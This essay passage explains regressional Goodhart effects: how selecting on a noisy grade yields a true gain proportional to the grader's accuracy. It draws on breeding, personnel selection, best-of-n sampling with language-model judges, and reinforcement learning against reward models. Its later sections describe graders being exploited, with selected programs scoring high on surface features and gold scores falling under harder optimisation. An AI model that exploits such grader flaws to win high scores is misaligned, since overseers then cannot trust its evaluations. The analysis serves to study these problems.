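Stricter selection always adds some quality here, but with diminishing returns. Keeping one memo in a hundred instead of one in ten requires ten times as many candidates and raises the true gain by only about half. The gap between grades and quality grows in proportion to the gain.

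### Why one comparison uses ρ and the other uses λ

The true gain of 0.99 is 50% of the rise in grades, so half of the apparent improvement was real. This fraction is λ. The same gain is 71% of what the organisation would have gained with a perfect grader, and this fraction is ρ.

With independent errors, λ equals ρ², but the true gain is proportional to ρ because noise has two effects. It spreads the grades out, so selection raises the average grade of the chosen memos 1/ρ times as much as it would with a perfect grader. It also means that each extra point of grade corresponds, on average, to only ρ² extra points of quality. The true gain is therefore 1/ρ × ρ² = ρ times the gain with a perfect grader.

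A grade that accounts for a quarter of the variance in quality has an accuracy of 0.5, the square root of a quarter, and delivers half the possible gain. The square root is needed because variance is in squared units, while the gain is an average number of points.

The organisation could recover the missing 29% by selecting harder, but it would need more than three times as many candidates for each memo it kept. To gain 1.40σ_V with the noisy reviewer, it would have to keep only the top 6% of memos instead of the top 20%.

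### The breeder's equation

Breeders choose parents by a trait they can measure, such as body weight, but an animal's weight depends on its feed and its health as well as its genes. Heritability, h², is the share of the variance in the trait that comes from additive genetic effects, the separate effects of gene variants that parents pass on. The breeder's equation predicts the change in the next generation:

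R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the average of the selected parents minus the average of their whole generation. The response, R, is the resulting change in the average from that generation to the next. If σ_P is the standard deviation of the measured trait and σ_A is that of its additive genetic part, then S = iσ_P and h = σ_A/σ_P, so the other common form is R = i · h · σ_A.

| Breeding | Grading memos |
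|---|---|
| Selection differential, S | Mean gain in grades, iσ_U |
| Heritability, h² | Reliability, λ, with independent errors |
| Square root of heritability, h | Accuracy, ρ |
| Spread of additive genetic values, σ_A | Spread of true quality, σ_V |
| Response, R | Mean gain in true quality |

Biologists also apply the equation to wild populations, where differences in breeding success take the place of a breeder's choices. In *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of red deer, females that gave birth earlier in the year tended to have more successful offspring over their lifetimes. The selection differential was 1.37 days earlier per generation and the heritability was 0.17. The equation therefore predicts that births will come about a quarter of a day earlier each generation, or 1.45 days earlier over the 45 years of the study. (The Price equation,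 a more general identity, covers cases like this in which some individuals simply count for more than others.)

The breeder's equation uses narrow-sense heritability, which counts only additive genetic effects, because offspring inherit only part of what makes their parents good. Some genetic effects depend on particular combinations of gene variants, and reproduction breaks those combinations up. Broad-sense heritability includes these effects as well. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of oak trees, had to use the broad-sense measure because it had no controlled crosses, and it warns that offspring do not necessarily inherit traits that depend on such combinations. The broad-sense measure would be the right one for memos, because the organisation uses the chosen memo itself, which keeps all of its quality.

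The shortfall also appears in a different place in the two cases. A bull that grew heavy on good pasture really is heavy, and the shortfall appears only in its calves. With Memo A, the shortfall is in the memo itself, which was never as good as its grade. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding than best-of-n sampling is, because high-graded outputs influence later outputs.

### How personnel psychologists reached the same result

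In the 1920s, psychologists judged an employment test by how much it reduced the error in predicting one person's performance. Clark Hull's index of forecasting efficiency was 1 − √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the test's accuracy. By this measure, a test with an accuracy of 0.50 is only 13% efficient, and reaching 50% requires an accuracy of 0.87. *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) cites a later survey that found an average accuracy of 0.22 for tests of job performance. A test with that accuracy would be only about 2% efficient on Hull's index.

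Taylor and Russell (1939) argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that this pessimism came from asking the wrong question. An employer who hires many people needs a larger share of them to turn out well, and can tolerate large errors about individuals. Taylor and Russell published tables that give the share of satisfactory employees among those hired, based on the accuracy of the test, the fraction of applicants hired, and the share of employees who would be satisfactory without the test.

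In the main example, half of the present employees are satisfactory and the test has an accuracy of 0.50. If the employer hires the top 30% of applicants by test score, 74% of those hired will be satisfactory, compared with 84% if it hires only the top 10%. Hiring the top 20% with this test yields a slightly higher share of satisfactory employees than hiring the top 65% with a perfect test.

The tables also apply to memos. If a grader's accuracy is 0.70, close to that of one reviewer, and half the memos in the pool are good enough to use, about 90% of the top-scoring fifth would be usable. If only 5% of the pool were good enough, 20% of the top fifth would be usable, and even a perfect grader could raise that only to 25%.

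Counting satisfactory employees treats them all as equally good. In 1946, Hubert Brogden avoided this by using average performance instead. He defined selective efficiency as the gain from hiring by the test, divided by the gain from hiring the same number of people by their actual performance. He proved that this ratio equals the correlation between test and performance when the relationship is linear and the two sets of scores have the same distribution shape. A test with a correlation of 0.50 therefore gives half the gain of a perfect test, whatever fraction of applicants is hired.

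In a sample as small as the eight memos, the share of the possible gain achieved can differ widely from the 71% that the correlation predicts for a large pool. Selecting the first reviewer's top memo yields 67% of the possible gain, selecting the top two yields 60%, the top three 100%, and the top four 57%.

The result took a long time to spread. Zeidner and Johnson mention a 1969 complaint that most textbooks on personnel selection still left it out. Meanwhile Brogden, in another article of 1949, had put a money value on performance and subtracted the cost of testing. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser developed his approach into a general theory of personnel decisions, and psychologists now call the result the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser model. Its basic formula is

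net benefit = N_s · i · ρ · SD_y − N · C.

Here N_s is the number of people hired, SD_y is the standard deviation of the money value of their performance, N is the number tested, and C is the cost of each test. If SD_y is an annual figure, the first term also needs multiplying by the number of years people stay.

Suppose the organisation needs 20 memos, one standard deviation of true quality is worth $1,000, and each candidate costs $50 to produce and grade. With 100 candidates, the gain in true quality is worth about $19,800 and the cost is $5,000, so the net benefit is about $14,800. With 200 candidates, the gain rises to about $24,800 and the cost to $10,000, so the net benefit is the same. With 400, true quality still rises, but the cost reaches $20,000 and the net benefit falls to about $9,200.

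Cronbach and Gleser also distinguished institutional decisions from individual ones. An institution makes many similar choices and cares about the total result. A good average does little for an applicant who is wrongly rejected or a client who receives one bad memo. Hull's index is a poor guide for the employer, but it correctly shows how little a moderately accurate grade reduces uncertainty about any single memo.

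### What the formula assumes

The formula requires expected quality to be a linear function of the grade. Normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed error guarantee this, but other combinations can satisfy it too. If the selection intensity is calculated from the actual grades instead of the normal curve, the formula for the average gain does not require normal distributions. Only the claim that ρ is the share of a perfect grader's gain requires the further condition about the shape of the distributions.

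The assumption rules out reviewers who can tell poor memos from sound ones but can't tell sound memos from excellent ones. Their grades might correlate well with quality across the whole pool, yet keeping the top 10% instead of the top 30% would gain nothing. It also rules out some heavy-tailed grading errors, for which expected quality stops rising at high grades. Brogden recommended that employers who doubted the straight line measure selective efficiency directly at their planned cutoff. This requires true performance scores for people on both sides of the cutoff, which an employer that hires only the top scorers doesn't have.

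The variances must also stay the same between measuring ρ and selecting. Reliability measured on a varied pool of memos would overstate the gain from choosing among similar ones. For the same reason, a second round of selection adds less than the first. Keeping the top fifth at a reliability of 0.5 reduces the variance in true quality to 61% of its original value, but a new reviewer's grades are just as noisy, so reliability among the remaining memos falls to 0.38. Keeping the best fifth of them by the new grade alone would add about 0.67σ_V, compared with 0.99σ_V in the first round.

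Finally, the formula requires the organisation to choose on the grade alone. If a manager reads the high-graded memos and rejects those that seem badly argued, the differences from the line no longer cancel. The gain will be larger than the formula predicts if the manager has good judgement and smaller if the manager merely dislikes unfamiliar ideas. Hiring can also break this condition, because the strongest candidates may turn down the offer. Selecting on several traits at once requires a version of the breeder's equation that includes how the traits vary together genetically. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* used this version for the plant *Brassica rapa*.

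### How predictions fared in hiring

Direct comparisons of predicted and actual benefits are rare, because employers seldom know how rejected applicants would have performed. Zeidner and Johnson describe one from 1973, in which Schmidt and Hoffman used cost accounting to estimate the losses from staff turnover among nurse's aides. Brogden's formula predicted savings close to the accounting estimates, even where the data violated the statistical assumptions. The Taylor-Russell approach and the fuller utility formula did equally well. These results are encouraging but come from a single job.

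Predictions for the whole economy have been much less reliable because of their inputs. John Hunter estimated that the US Employment Service, a public agency that refers job seekers to employers, could raise productivity by about $80 billion a year if it referred people by test score. He assumed an accuracy of 0.5, a standard deviation in productivity equal to 40% of wages, and selection of the top tenth of applicants, which corresponds to a selection intensity of 1.76. Multiplying these three numbers gives a gain of about 35%, which he applied to a wage bill of $230 billion.

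A National Academies committee reviewed the claim in *Evaluation of Economic Claims*. It accepted the formula for a single selective employer but changed all three numbers. It set the accuracy at 0.2, partly because it rejected Hunter's statistical corrections and partly because many employers already had a selection method of some value. The formula compares a test with random hiring, so these employers would gain only from the improvement in accuracy. The committee also reduced the standard deviation to 20% of wages and the selection intensity to 1.40. After allowing for savings that arrive in later years, it estimated about $10.75 billion.

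The committee gave 1.40 as the intensity for selecting one applicant in six, but that is the value for one in five. The value for one in six is 1.50, which would raise the estimate by only 7%. More seriously, such an intensity may not make sense for the whole agency, because most people whom one employer rejects will work somewhere else. If nine in ten applicants eventually find jobs, the intensity falls to 0.20 and the gain to about $1.5 billion. For the entire economy, where nearly everyone who wants a job has one, selection by itself creates almost no gain, although matching people to suitable jobs may create some.

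Estimates of accuracy are still changing. The accuracy of 0.51 for tests of general mental ability depends on a reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings. Substituting the 2024 meta-analysis's reliability estimate of 0.65 lowers the accuracy to 0.46. The gain is proportional to accuracy, so every predicted benefit falls by a tenth. Hunter and the committee disagreed by far more. Lowering the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the predicted benefit by 60%, and halving the standard deviation then halves what is left.

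### How predictions fared in breeding

Breeders can repeat selection for many generations and measure the result. They often report realised heritability, which is the total response divided by the total selection differential. It shows whether the response to a given amount of selection stays constant, but because it is calculated from the outcome, it can't show that anyone could have predicted the response.

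*Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* reports an experiment in which researchers bred some lines of fruit flies for resistance to alcohol and others for sensitivity. After 25 generations, the resistant flies took about 18 minutes to succumb in the test and the sensitive flies less than 3. The realised heritability was only 0.08 in one pair of lines and 0.07 in the other, so selecting on a grade with very low reliability can produce a large change if it continues long enough. Over the next ten generations, the lines showed almost no further response.

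In *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid*, researchers selected wasps for how many fruit flies they killed. Realised heritability was 0.167 over the first four generations, but it was not statistically different from zero over all seven. A trait can stop responding to selection because the population has lost genetic variation. When researchers crossed two lines of mice that had stopped responding to selection for larger nests, further selection raised nest size again. A trait can also stop responding because animals with extreme values have fewer surviving young.

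Occasionally the response is larger than the formula allows. *Genetic segregation for male body coloration and female mate preference* describes three generations of selection on the orange area of male guppies. In lines selected for more orange, the area more than doubled and the realised heritability was 1.47. Heritability is a share of variance and can't exceed 1, so either something else also increased the orange area or the estimate, which is about two standard errors above 1, was inaccurate. In lines selected for less orange, the area fell by only 16% and the realised heritability was 0.32, so a single straight line can't describe both results.

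A stricter test is to estimate heritability from animals outside the selected lines and compare the predicted response with the observed one. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* did this using an unselected control line. Body size responded less than predicted, and the predicted and observed ranges did not overlap even after accounting for estimation error and random genetic drift. The predicted change in maturity was in the wrong direction. The evidence of a mismatch was strong in the line selected for large size and borderline in the line selected for small size.

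Some of these failures matter less for memos, because an organisation that grades one pool and chooses once doesn't need the variances to stay the same for 25 generations. But it still needs the right value of ρ for that pool, and it could get this wrong as easily as the breeders did.

### Whether the regressional effect is harmless

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original essay on the four mechanisms, calls the regressional one "by far the most benign", although also the hardest to avoid. If it is the only mechanism present, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. This is consistent with the formula. As long as ρ is positive and the line is straight, the memo with the top grade has the highest expected quality, and stricter selection raises the average quality of the selected memos.

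*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* goes further and argues that the regressional effect is not an example of Goodhart's law. In the basketball example, height is an imperfect guide to ability both before and after a scout starts using it. Targeting height doesn't make it a worse measure or break its statistical relationship with ability. On this view, the effect shows only the obvious fact that people can't perfectly optimise what they can't perfectly measure. The essay proposes reserving the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. It allows one possible exception, since people may underestimate how much even highly correlated measures diverge at the extremes.

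Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had drawn the connection to diverging extremes more clearly, and that his later work conceded or addressed many of the points. He did not defend the name in detail.

The objection is right about the mechanism, since selection leaves the slope of the line at 0.5. The correlation between grade and quality falls from 0.71 in the large pool to 0.42 among the top fifth, but only because of restriction of range. An organisation that checked its grades only on the memos it had kept might wrongly conclude that the grades had stopped working. The essay mentions this fall but treats it as a separate matter.

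Calling the effect harmless is harder to defend, because organisations use grades for more than ranking. Suppose a consultant can reliably supply a memo with a quality of 75. A manager who takes Memo A's grade of 85 at face value will turn the consultant down, even though Memo A's expected quality is 72.5. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes this danger and suggests either calculating the expected quality from the grade or choosing with one measure and estimating quality with a second whose errors are independent.

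Taking the highest grade can be a mistake when some grades are more reliable than others. Suppose another memo has an average grade of 78 from nine independent reviewers. That average has a reliability of 0.9, so the memo's expected quality is 60 + 0.9 × 18 = 76.2. This memo is a better choice than Memo A, even though its grade is seven points lower. Taking the highest grade works only when the candidates come from the same pool and their grades are equally reliable, or when someone has already corrected the grades for any differences.

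The claim that more selection always helps assumes that the straight-line relationship between score and true quality still holds at the scores being selected. Organisations usually estimate ρ from ordinary memos, because most memos are ordinary. If they keep one memo in a thousand, they are relying on the line in a range where they may have seen only a handful of examples.

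## Best-of-n sampling with an imperfect grader

With best-of-n sampling, the organisation can have an AI system draft the same memo any number of times, n, and choose among the drafts. The formula for the gain in true quality still applies, except that m(n) replaces the selection intensity i. Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which depends only on n.

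The table gives m(n) for four batch sizes, along with the average results for a reviewer with reliability 0.5. The last two columns are in units of σ_V. In the same units, m(n) is the rise in true quality that a perfect grader would achieve.

| Drafts (n) | Expected maximum, m(n) | Rise in the winning grade at λ = 0.5 | Rise in true quality at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
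| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Suppose the drafts of one memo vary in quality as widely as the eight memos did, with an average of 60 and a σ_V of 9.7 points. The highest-graded of 16 drafts will then have an average grade of 84 but an average true quality of 72. With a perfect grader, the selected draft's true quality would average 77.

Keeping the best of 100 drafts gives an intensity of 2.51, slightly less than the 2.67 from keeping the top 1% of a large pool. The intensity is lower because the organisation must keep exactly one draft from each batch of 100, however good or bad the batch is, while from a large pool it can keep several excellent drafts that happen to arrive together.

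### Why the gain is proportional to accuracy

Let u be a draft's grade in standard deviations above or below the average grade. The line that best predicts true quality from the grade splits true quality into two parts:

V = average quality + ρσ_V · u + R.

The remainder R is the part of quality that the grade doesn't predict. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with the grade. If quality and grade are jointly normal, R is also independent of the grade, which is a stronger condition. R differs from the grading error X, which raises or lowers the grade and so correlates with it.

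The organisation picks the draft with the highest u and looks at nothing else. Each draft's R is independent of all n grades, so the fact that a draft won says nothing about its R, which still averages zero. The expected true quality of the winner is therefore above average by ρσ_V times the expected value of the highest u:

expected gain in true quality = ρ · σ_V · m(n).

A perfect grader has ρ = 1 and gains σ_V · m(n), so an imperfect grader achieves the fraction ρ of the possible gain at every n above 1. This is Brogden's 1946 result applied to selecting a single winner from a small batch. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (Jiang, Lu and Gao, 2026) and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) give essentially this proof. Jiang et al. call the result the "verifier-quality law", where a verifier is any system that scores candidates.

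Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, reached the same formula while working on robots. A robot may be unable to tell by looking whether a door opens by pushing or pulling, so their system proposes several actions and a verifier picks one. They wrote the gain in terms of the spread of true quality and the spread of the error, σ_X:

expected gain = m(n) · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²).

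This form shows that a wider spread of quality raises the gain in two ways, because the candidates differ more and the grade tracks those differences better. If quality and error start with equal spreads, doubling the spread of quality multiplies the gain by 2.5, while doubling the spread of error cuts it by 37%. An organisation whose 16 drafts are nearly identical will gain little from choosing among them, even with a good reviewer.

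Li and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 10,000 trials per setting and found a close match when quality was normally distributed. In further simulations, choosing by score still improved the result when quality followed a uniform distribution or a mixture of two overlapping normal distributions.

In the robot experiments, a robot without the verifier failed to open 44% of objects from categories absent from its training, averaged across those categories. With the verifier it failed on 21.5%, and with a perfect choice among the proposed actions it would have failed on 14%. The verifier achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement. This is encouraging for selection in general but doesn't test the formula, because the robot could try again after a failure and the verifier used the results of earlier attempts.

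### Why more candidates help so slowly

The upper tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−x²/2), where x is the number of standard deviations above the mean. The highest of n draws tends to lie near the point that only one draw in n exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. For very large n, m(n) approaches this value.

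Each extra draft adds less than the one before, because m(n) grows roughly as the square root of log n. Going from 4 drafts to 16 adds 0.74 to m(n), from 16 to 64 adds 0.58, and from 64 to 256 adds 0.48, though each step requires four times as many new drafts as the previous one. With a reviewer of reliability 0.5, the true gain from each step is about 30% smaller than with a perfectly reliable reviewer.

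√(2 ln n) is a poor estimate at practical values of n. It gives 2.35 for 16 drafts, which is a third too high, and 3.72 for 1,000 drafts, which is 15% too high. Li and colleagues used a more accurate approximation with two correction terms, which gives 1.85 and 3.27 for the same values of n.

### What an inaccurate grader costs in extra candidates

An organisation with an imperfect grader can make up for lost quality by generating more drafts. Suppose a perfect grader chooses among N drafts and a grader of accuracy ρ chooses among N′. Using the large-n approximation, their gains are equal when

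ρ · √(2 ln N′) = √(2 ln N).

Squaring both sides gives ln N′ = ln N / ρ², and hence

N′ = N^(1/ρ²).

If reliability is 0.5, the exponent 1/ρ² is 2, so the organisation would have to square the number of drafts to match a perfect grader. It would need 256 drafts to match a perfect grader's best of 16. If accuracy (ρ) is 0.5 instead, the exponent is 4 and it would need 65,536.

These figures are too high because they rely on √(2 ln n), which is inaccurate at these sizes. The exact condition is ρ · m(N′) = m(N). To match a perfect grader's best of 16 with a grader of reliability 0.5, m(N′) must be 1.77/0.71 = 2.50, which takes about 97 drafts.

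| Drafts with a perfect grader | Drafts needed at λ = 0.5, by N^(1/ρ²) | Drafts actually needed at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 16 | 256 | 97 |
| 64 | 4,096 | about 1,300 |

The approximation overstates the number of drafts needed because its error shrinks as n grows. It overstates m(n) by a third at 16 drafts but by less at 97, so between those two points m(n) rises by 41% while √(2 ln n) rises by only 28%.

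Reddy M and Karmakar proposed that a verifier with accuracy ρ needs N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing among N, and then tested the formula by simulation. At ρ = 0.5 and N = 4, 8 or 16, the formula overstated the required number by 8 to 24 times. The exact condition gave a number within 3.4% of the simulated one.

With 97 drafts instead of 16, the organisation pays for six times as much writing and grading. It might do better to grade fewer drafts, each more than once, which raises ρ.

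### How well the formula predicts real selections

Reddy M and Karmakar simulated selection with normally distributed scores, running 100,000 trials for each combination of accuracy and n, with up to 16,384 candidates. The results never differed from the formula by more than 0.007 standard deviations. This confirms the algebra, but real graders may not behave like the simulated ones.

Landesberg's experiment with language-model judges is a more useful test because it measured the share of the possible gain achieved with each judge, which should equal ρ under the formula. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.27 with the reference scores among answers to the same prompt, and choosing the answer it scored highest out of four achieved 21% of the possible gain. A comparison on 500 of the prompts covered five other judges.

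| Judge | Correlation among answers to the same prompt | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The prediction is within 6 percentage points for every judge. Correlations across all answers to all prompts would have predicted shares between 31% and 87%, which is too high for every judge.

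Tied scores probably explain part of GPT-5's shortfall. In 99% of cases the top score was a tie, so the choice among the tied answers was random. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. When many scores bunch near the top of the scale, the highest score in a batch is also closer to the average than m(n) implies.

GPT-5 chose the better of two answers in 78.5% of direct comparisons where its separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed. However, in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing answers in pairs did worse than scoring them separately.

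These results are weak evidence about large batches. With four candidates, the winner's grade is only about one standard deviation above the average, a range where ordinary data show clearly how quality rises with the grade. The four answers also came from different models and instructions, so they may have differed more than repeated drafts from one model. In a pilot with drafts from a single model, the correlation across all answers was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot covered 24 prompts, so its result is very uncertain.

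The formula fits less closely in video generation. Jiang and colleagues studied models that predict how a physical scene develops, using a benchmark that scores how closely the predicted video follows real physics. With 16 candidates instead of 4, the best video scored 9.2 points higher on average, but selecting by any of three automatic scores didn't reliably find the better videos. Across the scoring methods and batch sizes they tested, the correlation between automatic score and benchmark score explained 63% of the variation in the share of the possible gain that selection achieved. The relationship was less consistent across video models.

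### Where the prediction fails

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested the formula on computer programs, which can be run to get a gold score. They describe their paper as part position paper and part proof of concept, and most of its experiments are deliberately small.

In the larger of the two artificial tests, each task had a hidden target program drawn from about ten billion possible programs, and a candidate's gold score was the share of 16 test outputs that it reproduced. One grader was a simple linear model of surface features, such as how often each instruction appeared, and it didn't run the programs. Its scores correlated at about 0.50 with the gold scores, but when it chose among 4,096 candidates, its choices averaged only 0.32 times the gold score of a perfect grader's choices. A stronger grader, with an accuracy of about 0.77, reached 0.59 times.

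As the formula predicts, selection tended to work better on tasks where the simple grader was more accurate. But on 76% of tasks the result fell short of ρ. A grader that adds up points for surface features tends to give its highest scores to programs with many of those features, whether or not they compute the right answer. Such errors don't behave like independent noise, and they can be worst among the candidates that get selected.

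In a smaller test with a six-instruction language, the gold score of the simple grader's choices peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, barely above the 0.08 of a random program. A perfect grader reached 0.83. The formula can't produce such a fall when ρ is positive. In the larger test, the simple grader's results levelled off, and the stronger grader's were still improving at 4,096 candidates.

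With real language-model judges, the formula appeared to fail in the opposite direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 solutions to each programming problem and then judged them without running them. Its scores had a linear correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but when it chose among 32 candidates, its choices scored about 0.74 times as high as the best available solutions. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better, reaching 0.82 on one set of problems.

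This second failure is partly due to how the result was measured. The formula predicts the share of the possible gain over an average candidate, while Reddy M and Karmakar divided the gold score of the chosen solution by that of the best one. If the solutions to a problem average 0.7 and the best scores 1, picking at random already gives an average ratio of 0.7. The average solution scored 0.81 in a related run. The average was probably lower in the judge test, which left out problems on which all solutions scored the same, but the ratio of 0.74 still can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.12. This problem is minor in the artificial test with ten billion programs, because random programs scored only about 0.02.

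Solutions can receive badly inflated grades even when nobody has asked the model to deceive the judge. On 13% of the problems where solutions differed in quality, the weaker judge gave at least 0.8 to a solution with a gold score of 0.2 or less. The more solutions the organisation samples, the more likely it is to draw and select one of these.

### A version of the formula based on ranks

To fix the formula, Reddy M and Karmakar replaced the linear correlation with one based on ranks. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the grades, so changing the grading scale without changing that order leaves the winner the same, but it can change the linear correlation a great deal.

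Suppose a reviewer's grades are normally distributed and have a linear correlation of 0.71 with true quality. The grades are then converted to a new scale, on which each additional standard deviation of the old grade multiplies the score by 7.4. The correlation drops to 0.19 because a few very large scores dominate the calculation. But the conversion preserves the ranking of the drafts, so the same draft is always selected and the true gain is unchanged.

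In Landesberg's results, recalibrating the judges' scores with a function that never reversed their order raised the correlation across all answers by about 23% on average but barely changed the share of the possible gain that best-of-n selection achieved.

A copula describes how the ranks of two quantities are related, separately from the distribution of either one. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) defines the Gaussian copula, the version that Reddy M and Karmakar use. This copula is the joint distribution of the percentiles of two correlated standard normal variables, and their correlation, ρ_c, specifies it completely.

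To apply this to memos, suppose we convert the grades and true quality each to a normal distribution without changing their order. If the converted values are jointly normal with correlation ρ_c, then for a given n, ρ_c and the distribution of true quality determine the winner's expected quality, whatever the shape of the original grade distribution. If true quality was already normal, the expected gain is exactly ρ_c · σ_V · m(n). For other distributions, the organisation can estimate the gain by simulation.

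An organisation can estimate ρ_c from pairwise accuracy, because the earlier formula rearranges to

ρ_c = sin(π × (pairwise accuracy − ½)).

The answer doesn't depend on the grading scale.

On 21 programming problems, the rank-based method predicted the weaker judge's results with a median error of 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the linear correlation. This comparison favors the rank-based method because its prediction used the actual gold scores on each problem, including their average, whereas the linear prediction was simply ρ. Much of the improvement may come from including the average, which a linear method could also have done.

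Even with ranks, the proof assumes that grades never tie, but language-model judges produce many ties. A Gaussian copula also assumes that the agreement between ranks follows one pattern from the bottom of the scale to the top. A grader that separates good drafts from bad ones but overrates a few of the drafts it scores highest violates that assumption. In the artificial test with ten billion programs, the rank-based prediction still had an error of 0.14, which Reddy M and Karmakar attribute to errors that depend on the programs' features.

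### Whether reward-model accuracy predicts the result

If quality and error were normal and independent, a reward model's pairwise accuracy would determine ρ, and therefore the share of the possible gain that best-of-n sampling achieves. Two reward models with equal accuracy would then be equally useful.

Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models. They trained each from the same language model on the same preference data, after randomly reversing a different share of the preferences for each model. They treated each model in turn as the gold score and the other nine as graders, which made 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the improvement in gold score from selecting on the grader with that from selecting on the gold score itself.

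When graders chose among 1,280 responses per prompt, their pairwise accuracy correlated at 0.75 with this share of the possible gain, compared with 0.64 when they were used for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. It is stronger than that, but graders of similar accuracy did produce noticeably different results. In a more realistic test, they used publicly available reward models to choose the best of 32 responses and again found a positive but uneven relationship.

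Two graders with the same pairwise accuracy can differ in best-of-n sampling, because pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, while best-of-n uses only the top-ranked response. Suppose the true order of four memos, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. One grader ranks them B, A, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C. Each gets five of the six pairs right, but the first grader selects B, the second-best memo, and the other selects A, the best.

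Accuracy was most informative for reinforcement learning when the test pairs matched good responses with middling ones, and for best-of-n sampling when they matched middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-n sampling optimises less strongly towards the best responses than reinforcement learning does. This is a little surprising, since the winner of 1,280 candidates should be far above the middle.

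How well a grader's accuracy predicts best-of-n results also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Best-of-n results on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with the grader's accuracy on mathematics prompts, but at no more than 0.34 with its accuracy on other kinds of prompts. An organisation that tests a grader on marketing copy may learn little about how well the grader selects decision memos.

Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and the result of best-of-n sampling, from 0.64 to 0.66. For the same total number of responses, collecting more responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts.

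Some of the differences came from errors that the regressional model doesn't cover. When the gold score came from the reward model trained on unaltered preferences, selecting harder on the other models' scores rarely lowered it. The gold score from a model trained with 15% of preferences reversed eventually fell under nearly every grader, including some about as accurate as graders in the first case. Independent normal error can't cause such a fall, so Wen and colleagues suspect that other forms of Goodhart's law also contributed.

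## Reinforcement learning on a noisy grade

In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, the true gain still equals accuracy times the spread of quality times a measure of how strongly training optimizes the grade. But some grading errors that do harm in a single selection average out over a long training run, while the system learns lasting habits from others.

### The formula for training

Developers often penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the movement by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. At a divergence of 2 nats, a typical output is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as it was. Training then tries to maximise

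average grade − β · KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best distribution, shifting a little probability from one memo to another cannot improve this total. That requires the grade minus β times the logarithm of the change in probability to be the same for every memo. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(U/β).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponential rule for a single training step, but measures the penalty from the system's current distribution instead of its original one.

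Now suppose that grade and true quality are jointly normal across the original system's memos. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(U/β) produces another normal curve with the same spread and a mean that is higher by σ_U²/β. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared shift divided by 2σ_U², which here is σ_U²/(2β²). The average grade has risen by σ_U/β = √(2·KL) standard deviations, and this quantity takes the place of the selection intensity i.

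The step from grades to quality is the same as for best-of-n sampling. The reweighting depends only on the grade, so the part of quality that the grade doesn't predict still averages zero, and

gain in true quality = ρ · σ_V · √(2·KL).

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, √(2·KL) is 2. Training on a grade with a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors then raises average quality by 1.41σ_V, compared with 2σ_V for a perfect grader. If the system's memos start with an average quality of 60 and a σ_V of 9.7 points, training raises the average grade to 87 and the average quality to 74. A perfect grader would have raised the average quality to 79.

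Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 19 drafts also has a divergence of about 2 nats. With the same grader, the true gain is 1.30σ_V, slightly less than under the exponential rule, which gives the largest possible rise in the average grade for a given divergence.

Training against a grader of accuracy ρ takes 1/ρ² times as much divergence to match the result of training against a perfect grader. At a reliability (ρ²) of 0.5, that means 4 nats instead of 2. Similarly, best-of-n sampling with an imperfect grader takes N^(1/ρ²) drafts to match a perfect grader with N drafts, since its divergence grows roughly as ln n.

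### The Price equation

The Price equation gives the change in average quality without assuming normal distributions. Let w be the factor by which training changes a memo's probability, so that w averages 1 over the original memos. The new average quality is the average of w times V, and subtracting the old average leaves

change in average quality = Cov(w, V),

the covariance of weight and quality. The biological version has a second term for differences between parents and offspring. That term is zero here, because reweighting changes how often a memo appears but not how good it is.

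For example, suppose each additional 10 points of grade doubles the weight of a memo from the first table, which corresponds to a β of 14.4. If the eight memos start out equally common, Memo A's share rises from 12.5% to 43%. The average grade rises from 60 to 73.8, and the average quality rises from 60 to 66.5. The 6.5-point gain in quality is the covariance of weight and quality, and it is about half the gain in grades, as expected with a reliability of 0.5.

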